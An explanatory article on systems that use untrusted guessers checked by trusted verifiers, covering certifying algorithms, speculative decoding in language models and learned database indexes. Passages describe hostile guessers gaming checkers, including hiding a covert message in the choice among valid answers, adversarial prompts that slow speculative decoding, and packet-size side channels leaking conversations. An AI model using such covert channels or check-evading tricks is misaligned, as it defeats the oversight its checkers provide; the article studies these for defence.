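# Using untrusted models where a wrong guess costs time but never correctness

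## How a guess and an exact check fit together

Some computer systems give part of a job to an untrusted component and use its output only after a trusted process has checked it. A bad output wastes some time, but the system still reaches a right answer. The untrusted component is now often a learned model. Engineers use this arrangement when a small language model drafts text for a larger one, when a model predicts where a database keeps a record, when a processor guesses which way a program will branch, and when an AI system searches for a proof that a small trusted program will check. The principle is much older than these uses, and a colouring puzzle is enough to explain it.

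A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. Suppose someone wants to know whether the points can be painted with only two colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. A conventional program answers yes or no, but so does a program with a bug, so the answer alone tells the user very little. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this problem as its first tutorial example of a program that gives the user more than a yes or no.

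If the program answers yes, it also outputs the two-colouring. The user checks that the two ends of every edge have different colours. If they do, the answer is right, however the program reached it. If the program answers no, it outputs a cycle of odd length, such as a walk along five edges that ends where it began. The user checks that all five edges are in the graph, that each starts where the previous one ended, and that the last returns to the start. Such a cycle rules out a two-colouring because colours would have to alternate along it. If the first point is red, the second must be green, the third red, the fourth green and the fifth red, but the fifth edge joins the fifth point to the first, which is also red.

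Every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, so the program always has a cycle to give the user when no two-colouring exists. To check the answer, the user needs only the easy converse, that a graph with an odd cycle has no two-colouring. Finding the cycle takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which point passed its colour to which. If an edge has the same colour at both ends, the program traces the colours back from each end to the starting point. The two trails and that edge form a closed walk of odd length.

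The colouring program is the guesser, the untrusted component that proposes an answer, a value or an action. The colouring or the odd cycle is a certificate, extra data that makes the answer easy to check. The checker is the trusted process that accepts or rejects each guess. Its check is exact if it never accepts a wrong guess, whatever the guesser does. When the checker rejects a guess, a trusted process called the fallback does the job itself. Here the fallback might be a slow, simple colouring program that somebody has proved correct.

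A checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct by its own rules, but those rules can leave something out. Binary search, for example, looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the number could be. If the number is missing, McConnell and colleagues use two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger, as the certificate. In a sorted list, those entries prove that the number is absent. But if the program searches the unsorted list 3, 9, 5 for 5, it reports that 5 is absent and gives 3 and 9 as the certificate, which the checker accepts. The checker assumes the list is sorted, because testing that would mean reading the whole list, which takes longer than the search.

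### Certifying algorithms and program checking

A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with every output. The idea became a design rule in LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs, because of a bug. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how this happened. In 1991 LEDA gained a planarity test, a program that decides whether a graph can be drawn without any edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent the library's makers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a crossing-free drawing of a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. They took some days to find the mistake, which was in their implementation of a well-known and correct algorithm. From then on they wanted every program to supply a justification for its answers that the user could easily check.

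Some certificates are a line of algebra. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) gives the greatest common divisor as its example. For 21 and 15, a program returns 3 along with −2 and 3, because 3 = (−2 × 21) + (3 × 15). The checker confirms that 3 divides both 21 and 15 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 also divides the right-hand side of the equation, and therefore divides 3, so no common divisor can be larger than 3.

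By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also proved that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is about as fast. However, the construction is artificial and needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which is usually missing. Natural certificates can be slow to produce. For example, deciding whether a graph stays in one piece after the removal of any two points takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but the fastest certifying method they knew of took quadratic time.

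In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) designed checkers for existing programs, most of which don't produce certificates. Their checker may call the program repeatedly, on the given input and on others, and look for inconsistent answers. McConnell and colleagues state the guarantee that the checker accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the given input. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on another, the checker may accept or reject.

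Those extra runs take time, and Dumas and Kaltofen (2018) note in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* that such a checker can take longer than the job itself. They consider a customer who buys computation from a cloud service and wants to verify the result before paying. Checking makes sense for that customer only if it takes less work than redoing the job, so Dumas and Kaltofen require the check to use less computation than any known way of computing the answer from scratch.

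### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a guess costs g, a check costs v and the fallback costs f, and that a share p of the guesses passes the check. This share is the acceptance rate. The system pays for the guess and the check every time, and for the fallback only after a rejection, so its expected cost is

g + v + (1 − p)f.

The fallback alone would take time f, so guessing is worthwhile when p exceeds (g + v)/f.

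Suppose a guess and its check together take 20 units of time (g + v = 20) and the fallback takes 100 (f = 100). Guessing then saves time on average only if more than 20% of guesses are right. At p = 0.8, the expected time is 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, though any single job takes either 20 or 120. If every guess is wrong, every job takes 120, which is 20% longer than using the fallback alone. A useless guesser does no other harm, provided the system sets a deadline for guesses; without one, a guesser that never finishes would block the job indefinitely. If a check takes as long as the fallback, guessing can't save time on average at any acceptance rate.

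All of this assumes that the fallback could do the job alone and the guesser only makes it faster. People also use guessers to search for answers that no fallback can supply. McConnell and colleagues describe a simple program that takes a logical formula and tries random combinations of true and false for its variables until one makes the whole formula true. Each combination is easy to check. But if no combination works, the program runs forever, and a user who stops it after an hour can't tell whether a working combination exists.

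A search also differs in how long it takes. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the expected time to find a success is (g + v)/p. With g + v still at 20 and one guess in a hundred passing, that is 2,000, and it grows without limit as p falls towards zero.

Some randomised algorithms give a right answer and a valid certificate at least three times in four. McConnell and colleagues point out that a user can run such an algorithm, check the certificate and run it again after a rejection. This procedure never returns a wrong answer and needs at most 4/3 rounds on average, though the user cannot know in advance how long it will take.

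### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some useful checks are not quite exact. The standard example, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, tests whether an n-by-n table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. The checker draws a random column x of n zeros and ones. It computes Bx, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with Cx. Each of these three multiplications takes about n^2 steps.

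The two columns always agree if C is the true product, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong. McConnell and colleagues prove this for arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. If C is wrong, AB − C has a 1 somewhere, say in the k-th place of some row. Once the other entries of x are fixed, exactly one of the two possible values for the k-th entry makes that row times x equal 1, which exposes the error. A random x has that value half the time.

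One round of the check has a 50% chance of missing an error, but the checker can repeat it with fresh random columns, and each repetition halves that chance. After twenty rounds, a wrong product gets through less than once in a million times. The chance of a miss depends on the checker's own random draws, and the checker can make it as small as needed by running more rounds.

For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method of multiplying needs about a trillion multiplications of single entries, while twenty rounds of Freivalds' check need about six billion. Faster methods of multiplying narrow the gap, and many researchers expected the best possible method to nearly close it by using close to n^2 operations. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside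 researchers have re-proved one half of this result, that about n^2.25 operations are enough. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs an explicit algorithm whose exponent comes as close to 2.25 as one likes. The other half, that no method built from additions, subtractions and multiplications can achieve a lower exponent, rests on OpenAI's own proof, which includes a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which two separate checking programs accepted. By that lower bound, checking a product of large enough tables will always take fewer operations than recomputing it. The guaranteed advantage grows slowly, as n^0.25, which is only a factor of 10 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. The advantage in practice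 is much bigger, because the new result concerns growth rates and doesn't change how real software multiplies.

### Three conditions, and two kinds of guesser

A wrong guess is harmless only under three conditions. First, the check must be exact, or have an error that the checker controls. Second, the system must treat the guess as provisional and commit it (make it final) only after it passes, so that nothing takes effect before the check. Third, whoever is waiting must be able to tolerate the delay when a guess fails. Suppose the points of the graph are nurses, the edges join nurses who mustn't work together, and the two colours are the day shift and the night shift. If the hospital sends out the roster before checking it, nurses may already have changed their plans by the time the check rejects it. If the shift starts in five minutes, a fallback that takes an hour will finish too late.

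A hostile guesser calls for a stronger check than a mistaken one, because it picks errors that will pass, while a mistaken guesser makes errors without regard to the check. Casting out nines, a test of multiplication that al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, is much better at catching accidental errors than deliberate ones. To test 12 × 34 = 408, add up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. This gives 3 and 7 on the left, whose product 21 reduces to 3, and 408 also reduces to 3. A slip that produced 418 would fail, because 418 reduces to 4. But 480 passes, as does any other wrong answer that is off by a multiple of nine, so a hostile guesser can beat the test by adding nine to the correct answer.

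Replacing nine with a random prime from a large enough range fixes this, provided the prime is drawn after the answer is in. Freivalds' check depends just as much on this order, because a guesser given x beforehand could alter C in ways that leave Cx unchanged and pass every round. In Dumas and Kaltofen's protocols, the untrusted side has to send its answer before the checker sends a random challenge.

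A hostile guesser can also exploit a bug in the checker. The LEDA library has a program that finds the largest possible set of edges of which no two share a point. Its checker fits on one page, and its makers considered it too simple to be wrong. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, report that an attempt to verify the checker formally revealed that it did not check whether the proposed edges were in the graph. Customers and academics had used the library heavily for years without finding an error in its graph programs, so the gap seems to have done no damage, but a hostile program could have submitted invented edges and the checker would have accepted them.

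Even with a flawless checker, a hostile guesser can fail on purpose every time, which in the example above raises the time from 100 to 120. It can also choose among the right answers. If a two-colourable graph has twenty separate pieces, the colours in each piece can be swapped independently, so the graph has 2^20 valid colourings, a little over a million. The guesser can pass a twenty-bit message to anyone who knows the code by picking one of them. The checker has no grounds for rejecting any of these colourings, so it can't control which correct answer the guesser chooses.

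## Speculative decoding in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It can't compute the probabilities for the sixth token until it has picked the fifth, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the model, one after another. When the model serves a single user, each pass spends most of its time moving the model's weights (the billions of numbers that define it) from memory to the processor, and much less time on arithmetic.

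Scoring existing text is faster than generating it. Given five candidate tokens, the model has the input for all five positions at once, so it can compute the probabilities at every position in a single pass, reading its weights once instead of five times. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a model with 27 billion parameters. The matrix multiplications in one pass took 17.88 milliseconds for one token and 18.58 milliseconds for 64.

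In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model scores them all in one pass. The draft model is the guesser, and the large model and a rule for accepting tokens form the checker. In 2018 Stern and colleagues used the idea for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. In 2023 Leviathan, Kalman and Matias and, independently, Chen and colleagues published an acceptance rule that also works when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

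### One round, step by step

Chordiya (2026) built the method from scratch in *Lossless but Not Free* and describes a round as follows, where p is the large model's probabilities at any position and q is the draft model's.

1. The draft model writes K tokens one at a time. The program draws each token from q and keeps a record of q.
2. The large model reads all K tokens in one pass. It computes p at each of their positions and at the position after the last one.
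3. The program goes through the drafted tokens in order and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). A token always passes if p gives it at least as much probability as q does. If p gives it half as much, it passes half the time.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft, because those tokens continue a text that no longer exists. It then draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all K tokens pass, it draws one extra token from p at the next position.

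Each round therefore adds between 1 and K + 1 tokens to the text and uses one pass of the large model. The fallback takes almost no extra computation, because the pass that led to the rejection also supplies the probabilities for the replacement. Even with a useless draft model, the system still produces one token per pass, as in plain decoding, and loses only the time spent on drafting. The rule is simpler with greedy decoding, where the program accepts a drafted token if it is the large model's top choice and otherwise writes the top choice instead.

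### Why the output follows the large model exactly

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the target model and q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the draft model. The draft model proposes A too often, so the program accepts A only 5/7 of the time, which lowers its share of the output to 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The program always accepts B and C, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. In the remaining 20% of cases, it draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, which is (0, 0.1, 0.1), scaled to (0, 0.5, 0.5). B and C each gain 0.1, which brings them to 0.3 and 0.2, as in p.

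| Token | p | q | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The totals equal p, and the same argument works for any p and q. The chance that the draft model proposes a token y and that y passes is

q(y) × min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y)).

Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, which is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities. The chance of a rejection is whatever remains, and that equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. The program divides by this same sum when it scales the positive part of p − q. The two cancel, so the chance of a rejection followed by y as the replacement is max(0, p(y) − q(y)). The total chance of writing y is then

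min(p(y), q(y)) + max(0, p(y) − q(y)) = p(y).

This holds at every position, whatever text came before, so the whole output has the same probabilities as text from the large model alone.

The check is exact only in the sense that each token appears as often as it should, since no single token is right or wrong. The proof doesn't require q to be any good, but the drafted token must really come from q. If a hostile guesser reported q = p and submitted the token A every time, the ratio p/q would always be 1, every A would pass, and the text would consist only of A. A trusted program therefore has to draw the tokens from q. Greedy decoding doesn't need this precaution because its rule never uses q.

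### How many tokens a round yields

If each drafted token passes with the same probability a once the tokens before it have passed, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a^2 + … + a^K = (1 − a^(K+1))/(1 − a).

The 1 is the token the large model always supplies, and a^2, for instance, is the chance that the first two drafted tokens both pass. For a = 0.8 and K = 4, the result is 3.36. Drafting eight tokens instead of four raises it only to 4.33, and it never exceeds 5 at any draft length.

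Measured yields for long drafts fall below the formula's predictions because the acceptance rate a isn't constant. Tokens further into a draft are harder to guess, especially for drafters that propose a whole block at once, choosing each token without seeing the ones before it. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, tested one such drafter, DFlash, with greedy decoding on the more predictable half of their benchmarks. When they doubled the number of positions per pass from 8 to 16, the yield rose from 5.37 to 6.60 tokens. With a constant acceptance rate, it would have reached about 7.3.

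The formula can also underestimate the yield if someone uses the wrong rate. In one of Chordiya's experiments with four drafted tokens per round, 43% of drafted tokens ended up in the text. At a rate of 0.43, the formula gives 1.7 tokens per round, but the actual yield was 2.7. The 43% figure includes every token after a rejection as a failure, although the program never tested those tokens. Of the tokens it did test, between 66% and 73% passed at each of the four positions, and a rate of 0.7 gives about 2.8 tokens per round.

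### Measured speed

Speedups reported in 2026 vary widely. Li and colleagues had AI agents rewrite the decoding software for each combination of model and hardware. When handling one request at a time, the released systems they started from ran 4.46 times as fast as plain decoding, and the rewritten systems ran 10.87 times as fast. Part of the gain came from checking a tree of alternative continuations in each pass instead of a single chain.

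A draft model normally sits idle while the large model checks its last draft. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) ran the draft model on a separate processor so that it could use this time to prepare new drafts for the most likely results of the check. Their method was on average 30% faster than the strongest existing methods and up to five times as fast as plain decoding.

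The speedup shrinks when a server handles many requests together. Each time the processor reads the weights, it already uses them for the whole batch, so it has less spare capacity for checking drafts. In one released system that Li and colleagues measured, the speedup fell from 3.40 times with one request to 1.89 times with 24. Across their tests with batches, the rewritten software raised the average speedup from 1.94 to 3.93 times.

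On a laptop, drafting can make decoding slower. Chordiya's best pairing ran 1.61 times as fast as plain decoding, but three of the five pairings were slower than plain decoding with four drafted tokens, one of them running at a third of the speed. In that pairing, the draft model took 18.0 milliseconds per token, while the larger model needed only 13.6. Another pairing had a fast enough draft model, but its software reread the weights for each token when checking several at once, so a pass over five tokens took nearly four times as long as a pass over one.

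As with any guesser, guessing and checking take time, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't guarantee more speed. Zhou and colleagues note that a change speeds up decoding only if it raises the number of tokens per round by a larger factor than the time per round. When they lengthened the drafts of Eagle-3, which writes its tokens one at a time, from 7 tokens to 15, the yield rose 18%, from 4.69 to 5.53 tokens per round. But speed fell from 616 to 547 tokens per second, which means that each round took about a third longer.

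Comparisons between published methods also need care. On a set of school mathematics problems, the papers' own figures put the gap between the fastest and slowest of four drafters at 4.60 times plain decoding speed. The gap fell to 1.53 times when Zhou and colleagues trained all four on the same data and ran them in the same software, so much of the apparent advantage of one design over another had come from differences in training and testing.

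### What "lossless" means on real hardware

Developers usually describe speculative decoding as lossless, which is provably true in exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tests Orthrus, a system in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters drafts for itself. It compares Orthrus's greedy output with the same model's plain greedy output on 1,190 prompts, with at most 128 new tokens each.

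In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits, 45% of the outputs matched exactly. In float16, which is also 16 bits but has three more bits of precision, 87% matched. In 32-bit arithmetic, all 1,190 matched. The acceptance procedure was therefore working, and rounding caused the mismatches.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A processor adds up thousands of products to score a token, and it may group them differently when a pass covers five positions instead of one, which changes the scores slightly. If two tokens are almost tied for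 first place, this change can swap them, and the two texts then differ from that point on.

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) found that checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 60% of 150 outputs from a small model in bfloat16. Routine serving practices changed even more outputs. Padding the prompt to a standard length changed 68%, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. Repeating the plain computation changed none of 60 outputs. A service that batches requests may therefore already return different text than it would if it processed each request alone, even without speculative decoding.

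Every first difference occurred at a near-tie, where the top token was less than one and a half times as likely as the runner-up. About 11% of all positions were that close, so a text of 128 tokens has around fourteen places where a swap could occur. In principle, a hostile guesser could have a little influence at these positions, since the number of tokens it proposes could affect the rounding and tip a near-tie. It can't promote a token to which the large model gives a clearly lower probability.

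Khan and Kumar R found that redoing each near-tie with a one-token pass reduced the number of differing outputs only from 61 to 58 out of 100. Most differences remained because the model reuses stored intermediate results from earlier tokens, which already contained rounding differences from the wider passes. Recomputing those results as well removed every difference, but it took 7.2 passes per token, compared with one for plain decoding.

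Giving every pass the same width, whether or not it contained drafted tokens, had much less overhead. With this fixed width, decoding produced identical text with and without drafts on all 100 prompts, and drafting reduced the number of passes to 0.75 per token. Both versions still differed from one-token-at-a-time decoding on 66 prompts, though there's no reason to treat the one-token output as more accurate.

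Text that differs from the output of plain decoding isn't necessarily worse. In one mismatch found by Koziev and colleagues, plain decoding produced a sentence saying that fluoride may "create" damage, while the faster system used "cause". In bfloat16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched exactly but only 11% of English poems did, which makes sense because a poem can continue in many almost equally good ways. They found no systematic loss on tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions, but they didn't test models that call other software, where one changed word in a command could alter everything that follows.

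However, task accuracy is a weak test of whether a system is lossless. Li and colleagues deliberately built faulty systems that distorted the scores of every seventh token in the vocabulary late in a text, and the change in task accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Requiring identical text doesn't work either, because it would reject sound systems that chose differently between nearly tied tokens.

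They instead fed each output back through the original software and checked whether every token was its top choice. The original system's output fails this test on 0.72% of tokens, almost all of them near-ties. They rejected a new system if it failed significantly more often than that, or if it produced more large mismatches than the original. The test catches faults that accuracy scores miss, but because it is statistical, it could miss a rare fault.

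### Rules that accept more tokens

Some systems give up the guarantee to gain speed. Medusa and Hydra draft with small modules attached to the large model. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, point out that when they sample tokens, they use "typical acceptance", which accepts any drafted token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. The output then no longer follows p. Hao and Mou (2026), in *Cactus*, propose a more controlled version, which raises the large model's probability for the token the draft model proposed. A setting limits how far the output can differ from p.

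On school mathematics problems, with 20 tokens drafted per round, the strict rule accepted an average of 5.44 tokens, typical acceptance 7.23 and Cactus 7.50. The relaxed rules scored slightly higher than the large model alone on those problems and slightly lower on a set of about 200 hard science questions. With a larger model as the checker, Cactus scored higher on the science questions too. These results show no clear harm from the relaxed rules, but they are little evidence about other tasks.

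The relaxation can be substantial for a single token. In the example with A, B and C, the Cactus formula at a setting of 0.75, the lower of the two that Hao and Mou report, would accept every drafted token, so the output would follow the draft model's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A hostile draft model also gains influence over the text. If it always proposes a token to which the large model gives a probability of 0.1%, that token appears about 4% of the time under Cactus at the same setting, compared with 0.1% under the strict rule.

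### Text that slows the system down

The acceptance rate depends on the text, so anyone who supplies part of the text can influence the speed. Jones and colleagues studied an attacker who controls a document, such as a news article, that someone else's application will process. The attacker adds twenty tokens chosen to make the draft model's predictions differ more from the large model's.

The attack worked best on news summaries with Eagle-3 as the drafter. With greedy decoding, the system went from 5.68 tokens per pass to 1.77, so the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. When the model sampled tokens instead, the speedup fell from 2.78 to 0.96. In a system with a separate small draft model, it fell from 1.32 to 0.90. A speedup below 1 is slower than decoding without drafting, so the operator would do better to switch drafting off. Twenty random tokens had almost no effect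 on the summaries.

The acceptance rule still works under attack, so the output is what the large model would write for that input. But the added tokens also change what the large model writes. In the Eagle-3 case with greedy decoding, a score for how well summaries matched the reference versions fell from 24.2 to 9.7. When Jones and colleagues tried to preserve the quality of answers to mathematics problems, most of their attacks lost at least two thirds of their effect.

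Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, report an attack that is harder to notice. It raised the average time per answer on mathematics problems by 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. Against Eagle-3, it cut decoding speed by 77%. The attack was easier to notice on programming problems, where the same added text reduced the share of correct programs from 83% to 68%.

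Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Mistletoe*, describe an attack that roughly halved the speedup from speculative decoding on average. In one case the speedup fell from 5.47× to 1.83×, which is still faster than plain decoding. They call the attack stealthy, but in that case a measure of how unnatural the output looks rose from 2.5 to 49.2.

All three attacks need detailed access to the models while the attacker prepares the text, and Jones and colleagues found that text prepared against one large model worked poorly against another. At worst, the attacker removes the whole speedup and wastes the computation spent on drafts. That could still matter to a service that bought its hardware expecting drafting to triple its speed. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the acceptance rate and switching to plain decoding when it drops sharply. The first hostile requests would still be slow, and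 nobody has yet measured how well this defence works.

### What packet sizes reveal

Speculative decoding can also leak information about a conversation through a side channel that the acceptance rule does not close. Chat services usually stream an answer as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet, and a round with five accepted tokens produces a bigger packet than a round with none. The sequence of packet sizes therefore shows where the draft model guessed well, which depends on the text.

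In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested what an eavesdropper on the network could learn. They recorded the packet sizes for 50 medical questions, trained a classifier on the recordings and used it to identify which question a new sequence of packets belonged to. Guessing at random would be right 2% of the time. With a server more than 1,500 miles away, the classifier was right 77.6% of the time when the model's choice of words varied little, and 24% when it varied more. With a drafter that copies from a store of earlier conversations, accuracy reached 100%.

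A real eavesdropper wouldn't know the exact wording of the questions. When Wei and colleagues rephrased them, the classifier still identified up to 40% of them, depending on the drafter, which is enough to suggest what illness somebody is asking about.

Every defence increases bandwidth or delay. Padding all packets to the same size reduced the attack to chance level but multiplied the amount of data in each packet by 230, not counting the parts that carry no text. Padding by random amounts cut the attack's accuracy by about 70% and multiplied the data by up to 8.7. The server can also send the tokens from twenty rounds together, but the user then sees the text arrive in bursts. This reduced accuracy from 65% to 9% for one drafter, but only from 100% to 52% for the one that copies from stored conversations. Spreading the tokens evenly over time would also hide the pattern, but it would slow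 the output by an amount that wasn't measured.

The drafter that copies stored text can also leak that text to users. When several tokens arrive together, the draft was right, so those words must be in the store. A user can therefore extract the store's contents by prompting the model and noting which words arrive in groups. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different sequences in three hours this way. They recommend filling such a store only with public text.

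## Learned database indexes and filters

A database uses an index to locate records. Suppose a table holds a million customer records, sorted by a key, the customer number. Binary search finds any customer in at most 20 comparisons, because 2^20 is just over a million. Databases usually speed up the search with a B-tree, a shallow tree in which each node splits the keys into many smaller ranges.

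In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of model, since it takes a key and predicts the record's position to within one page. They proposed training a model to make this prediction instead. If the keys are a million consecutive numbers starting at 1,000,000, a single subtraction gives the exact position of any of them. Real keys are less regular, so the model's prediction is usually only close, and an ordinary search has to find the exact position.

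### From a prediction to an exact answer

The model predicts a key's position, and a search through the sorted keys around that position checks the prediction. After training, the program runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error in each direction. No stored key can lie further than that from its predicted position, so a later lookup only has to search within that range.

Suppose the table has a million keys and the largest error is 64 positions either way. The key must then be in a range of 129 positions, which takes at most 8 comparisons to search instead of 20.

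Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Piecewise Linear Approximation in Learned Index Structures*, give an example with 15 keys and a model whose predictions are off by at most one position. Positions 8, 9 and 10 hold the keys 28, 31 and 46. For the key 31, the model predicts position 10, so the program searches positions 9 to 11 and finds the key at 9. For the key 30, which isn't stored, the model predicts position 9. The program searches positions 8 to 10 and finds 28 and 31 next to each other, which proves that 30 is absent, as in binary search. For absent keys, which the program couldn't test in advance, Kraska and colleagues also require that the model's prediction never fall as the key rises.

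Making fewer comparisons doesn't save time if the guess is slow. Kraska and colleagues first tried a small neural network on 200 million web-server records. In standard machine-learning software, it took about 80,000 nanoseconds per lookup, compared with about 300 for a B-tree. After they compiled simple models into fast code, a prediction took around 30 nanoseconds. Their indexes were then up to 70% faster than B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory.

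### The PGM-index and ALEX

The PGM-index starts from a fixed error bound. With a bound of 64, it fits a straight line that predicts the positions of the first keys, extends the line as long as every key is within 64 positions of its predicted position, and then starts a new line. It then fits lines to the sorted list of each segment's first key, and repeats this until only one line remains. A lookup starts at that line and, at each level, uses the line's prediction and a short search to find the right segment one level down. The last search is in the data.

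The size of this index is limited even when the data is very irregular. A horizontal line through the middle of 129 consecutive positions is never off by more than 64, so a million keys need at most 7,752 segments at the bottom level. In practice, the short searches between levels are slow because they wait for memory. *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the upper levels contained less than 1% of the segments but took over 80% of the lookup time. Better search methods and settings made lookups up to 2.31 times as fast.

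New data is a more serious problem, because inserting one key moves every later key by one position. If a hundred new keys enter at the start of the table, a prediction that was exact is now off by 100. A search that still used the old error bound of 64 would report a stored key as missing. The PGM-index avoids this by collecting new keys in separate buffers, which it merges into the main structure from time to time. Each query then has to search the buffers as well, as Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *HIRE*.

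ALEX instead divides the data into nodes, each with its own straight-line model and an array with gaps for new keys. A new key goes to its predicted position, and if that is taken, ALEX shifts the neighbouring keys towards the nearest gap. When an array is about 80% full, ALEX copies it into a larger one or splits it in two, and refits the model. If a lookup doesn't find the key at its predicted position, ALEX checks 1, 2, 4, 8 and more places away until it has passed the key, then searches the last interval. This search doesn't rely on a recorded bound on the model's error, so it returns the correct result even when a bad model makes it slower.

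However, the search covers only the node selected by models higher in the tree. If an insertion and a later lookup reach different nodes, the database reports a stored key as absent. Namuganga and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Synchronized Rebuilds*, found this fault in a version of ALEX built for many simultaneous users. Rounding at the boundary between two nodes had put a key in the right-hand node, while lookups went to the left-hand one. Their fix was to check the neighbouring nodes too when a lookup finds nothing.

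They also found bookkeeping errors that could detach branches of the tree. In eight stress tests of the released version, one run crashed and three lost 19% to 92% of the sampled keys. The standard benchmark had missed the lost keys because it never read inserted keys back. After the fixes, all 120 test runs found every key. Two of the four other concurrent learned indexes they tested also lost keys or stopped making progress, though a substitute math routine may have contributed.

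### Consistency and robustness

Researchers who study algorithms with predictions measure how many times worse an algorithm performs than the best possible with everything known in advance. Consistency is the ratio the algorithm guarantees when the prediction is perfect, and robustness is the ratio it guarantees for any prediction.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such algorithms with a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and has a forecast of how many days the skiing will last. One rule is to buy on day 50 if the forecast is at least 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise.

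If the forecast is long and correct, the skier pays 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, a total of 149, while buying at once would have cost 100. If the forecast is long but the skiing stops after day 50, the skier has paid 149 instead of 50. If the forecast is short but the skiing lasts 200 days, the cost is 299 instead of 100. The rule therefore has a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule guarantees a ratio of 2, so the skier accepts a worse ratio when the forecast is bad in return for a better one when it is good.

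An index can do better than the skier because it can test a prediction immediately. Zhao and colleagues stress that an error bound alone doesn't make an index robust. The bound holds only for the model and data that produced it. Robustness requires a limit that holds for any prediction, which the index can guarantee by searching the whole table when the prediction fails.

In the example with a million keys, the program can first compare the wanted key with the two entries at the ends of the 129-position range. If the key lies between them, 8 more comparisons finish the search, for a total of 10. If it doesn't, the program runs the full search, for a total of at most 22. A good prediction halves the number of comparisons, and a bad prediction adds at most 10%.

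### When learned indexes are faster

*ALEX* (2019), which introduced the index of that name, reported that it consistently beat the B+-tree, the usual database form of the B-tree, across mixes of reads and writes. *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?* (2022) more cautiously called a concurrent version of ALEX "almost ready" and recommended considering how hard a dataset is to model.

Namuganga and Bindschaedler's measurements of 13 indexes, taken in more than 4,000 runs, support that caution. In one test, 16 threads added 300 million keys from book-popularity data to an index that already held 100 million. The table compares their repaired version of ALEX with a B+-tree and with ART, a conventional tree that branches on successive parts of the key. The lookup times come from a separate run in which 90% of operations were lookups.

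| | ALEX | B+-tree | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for all insertions (seconds) | 17.2 | 25.5 | 21.8 |
| Median lookup (nanoseconds) | 456 | 918 | 718 |
| Peak memory, including test data (GB) | 18.0 | 15.4 | 29.4 |
| Insertions slower than 100 microseconds | 70,928 | 6,943 | 103,187 |

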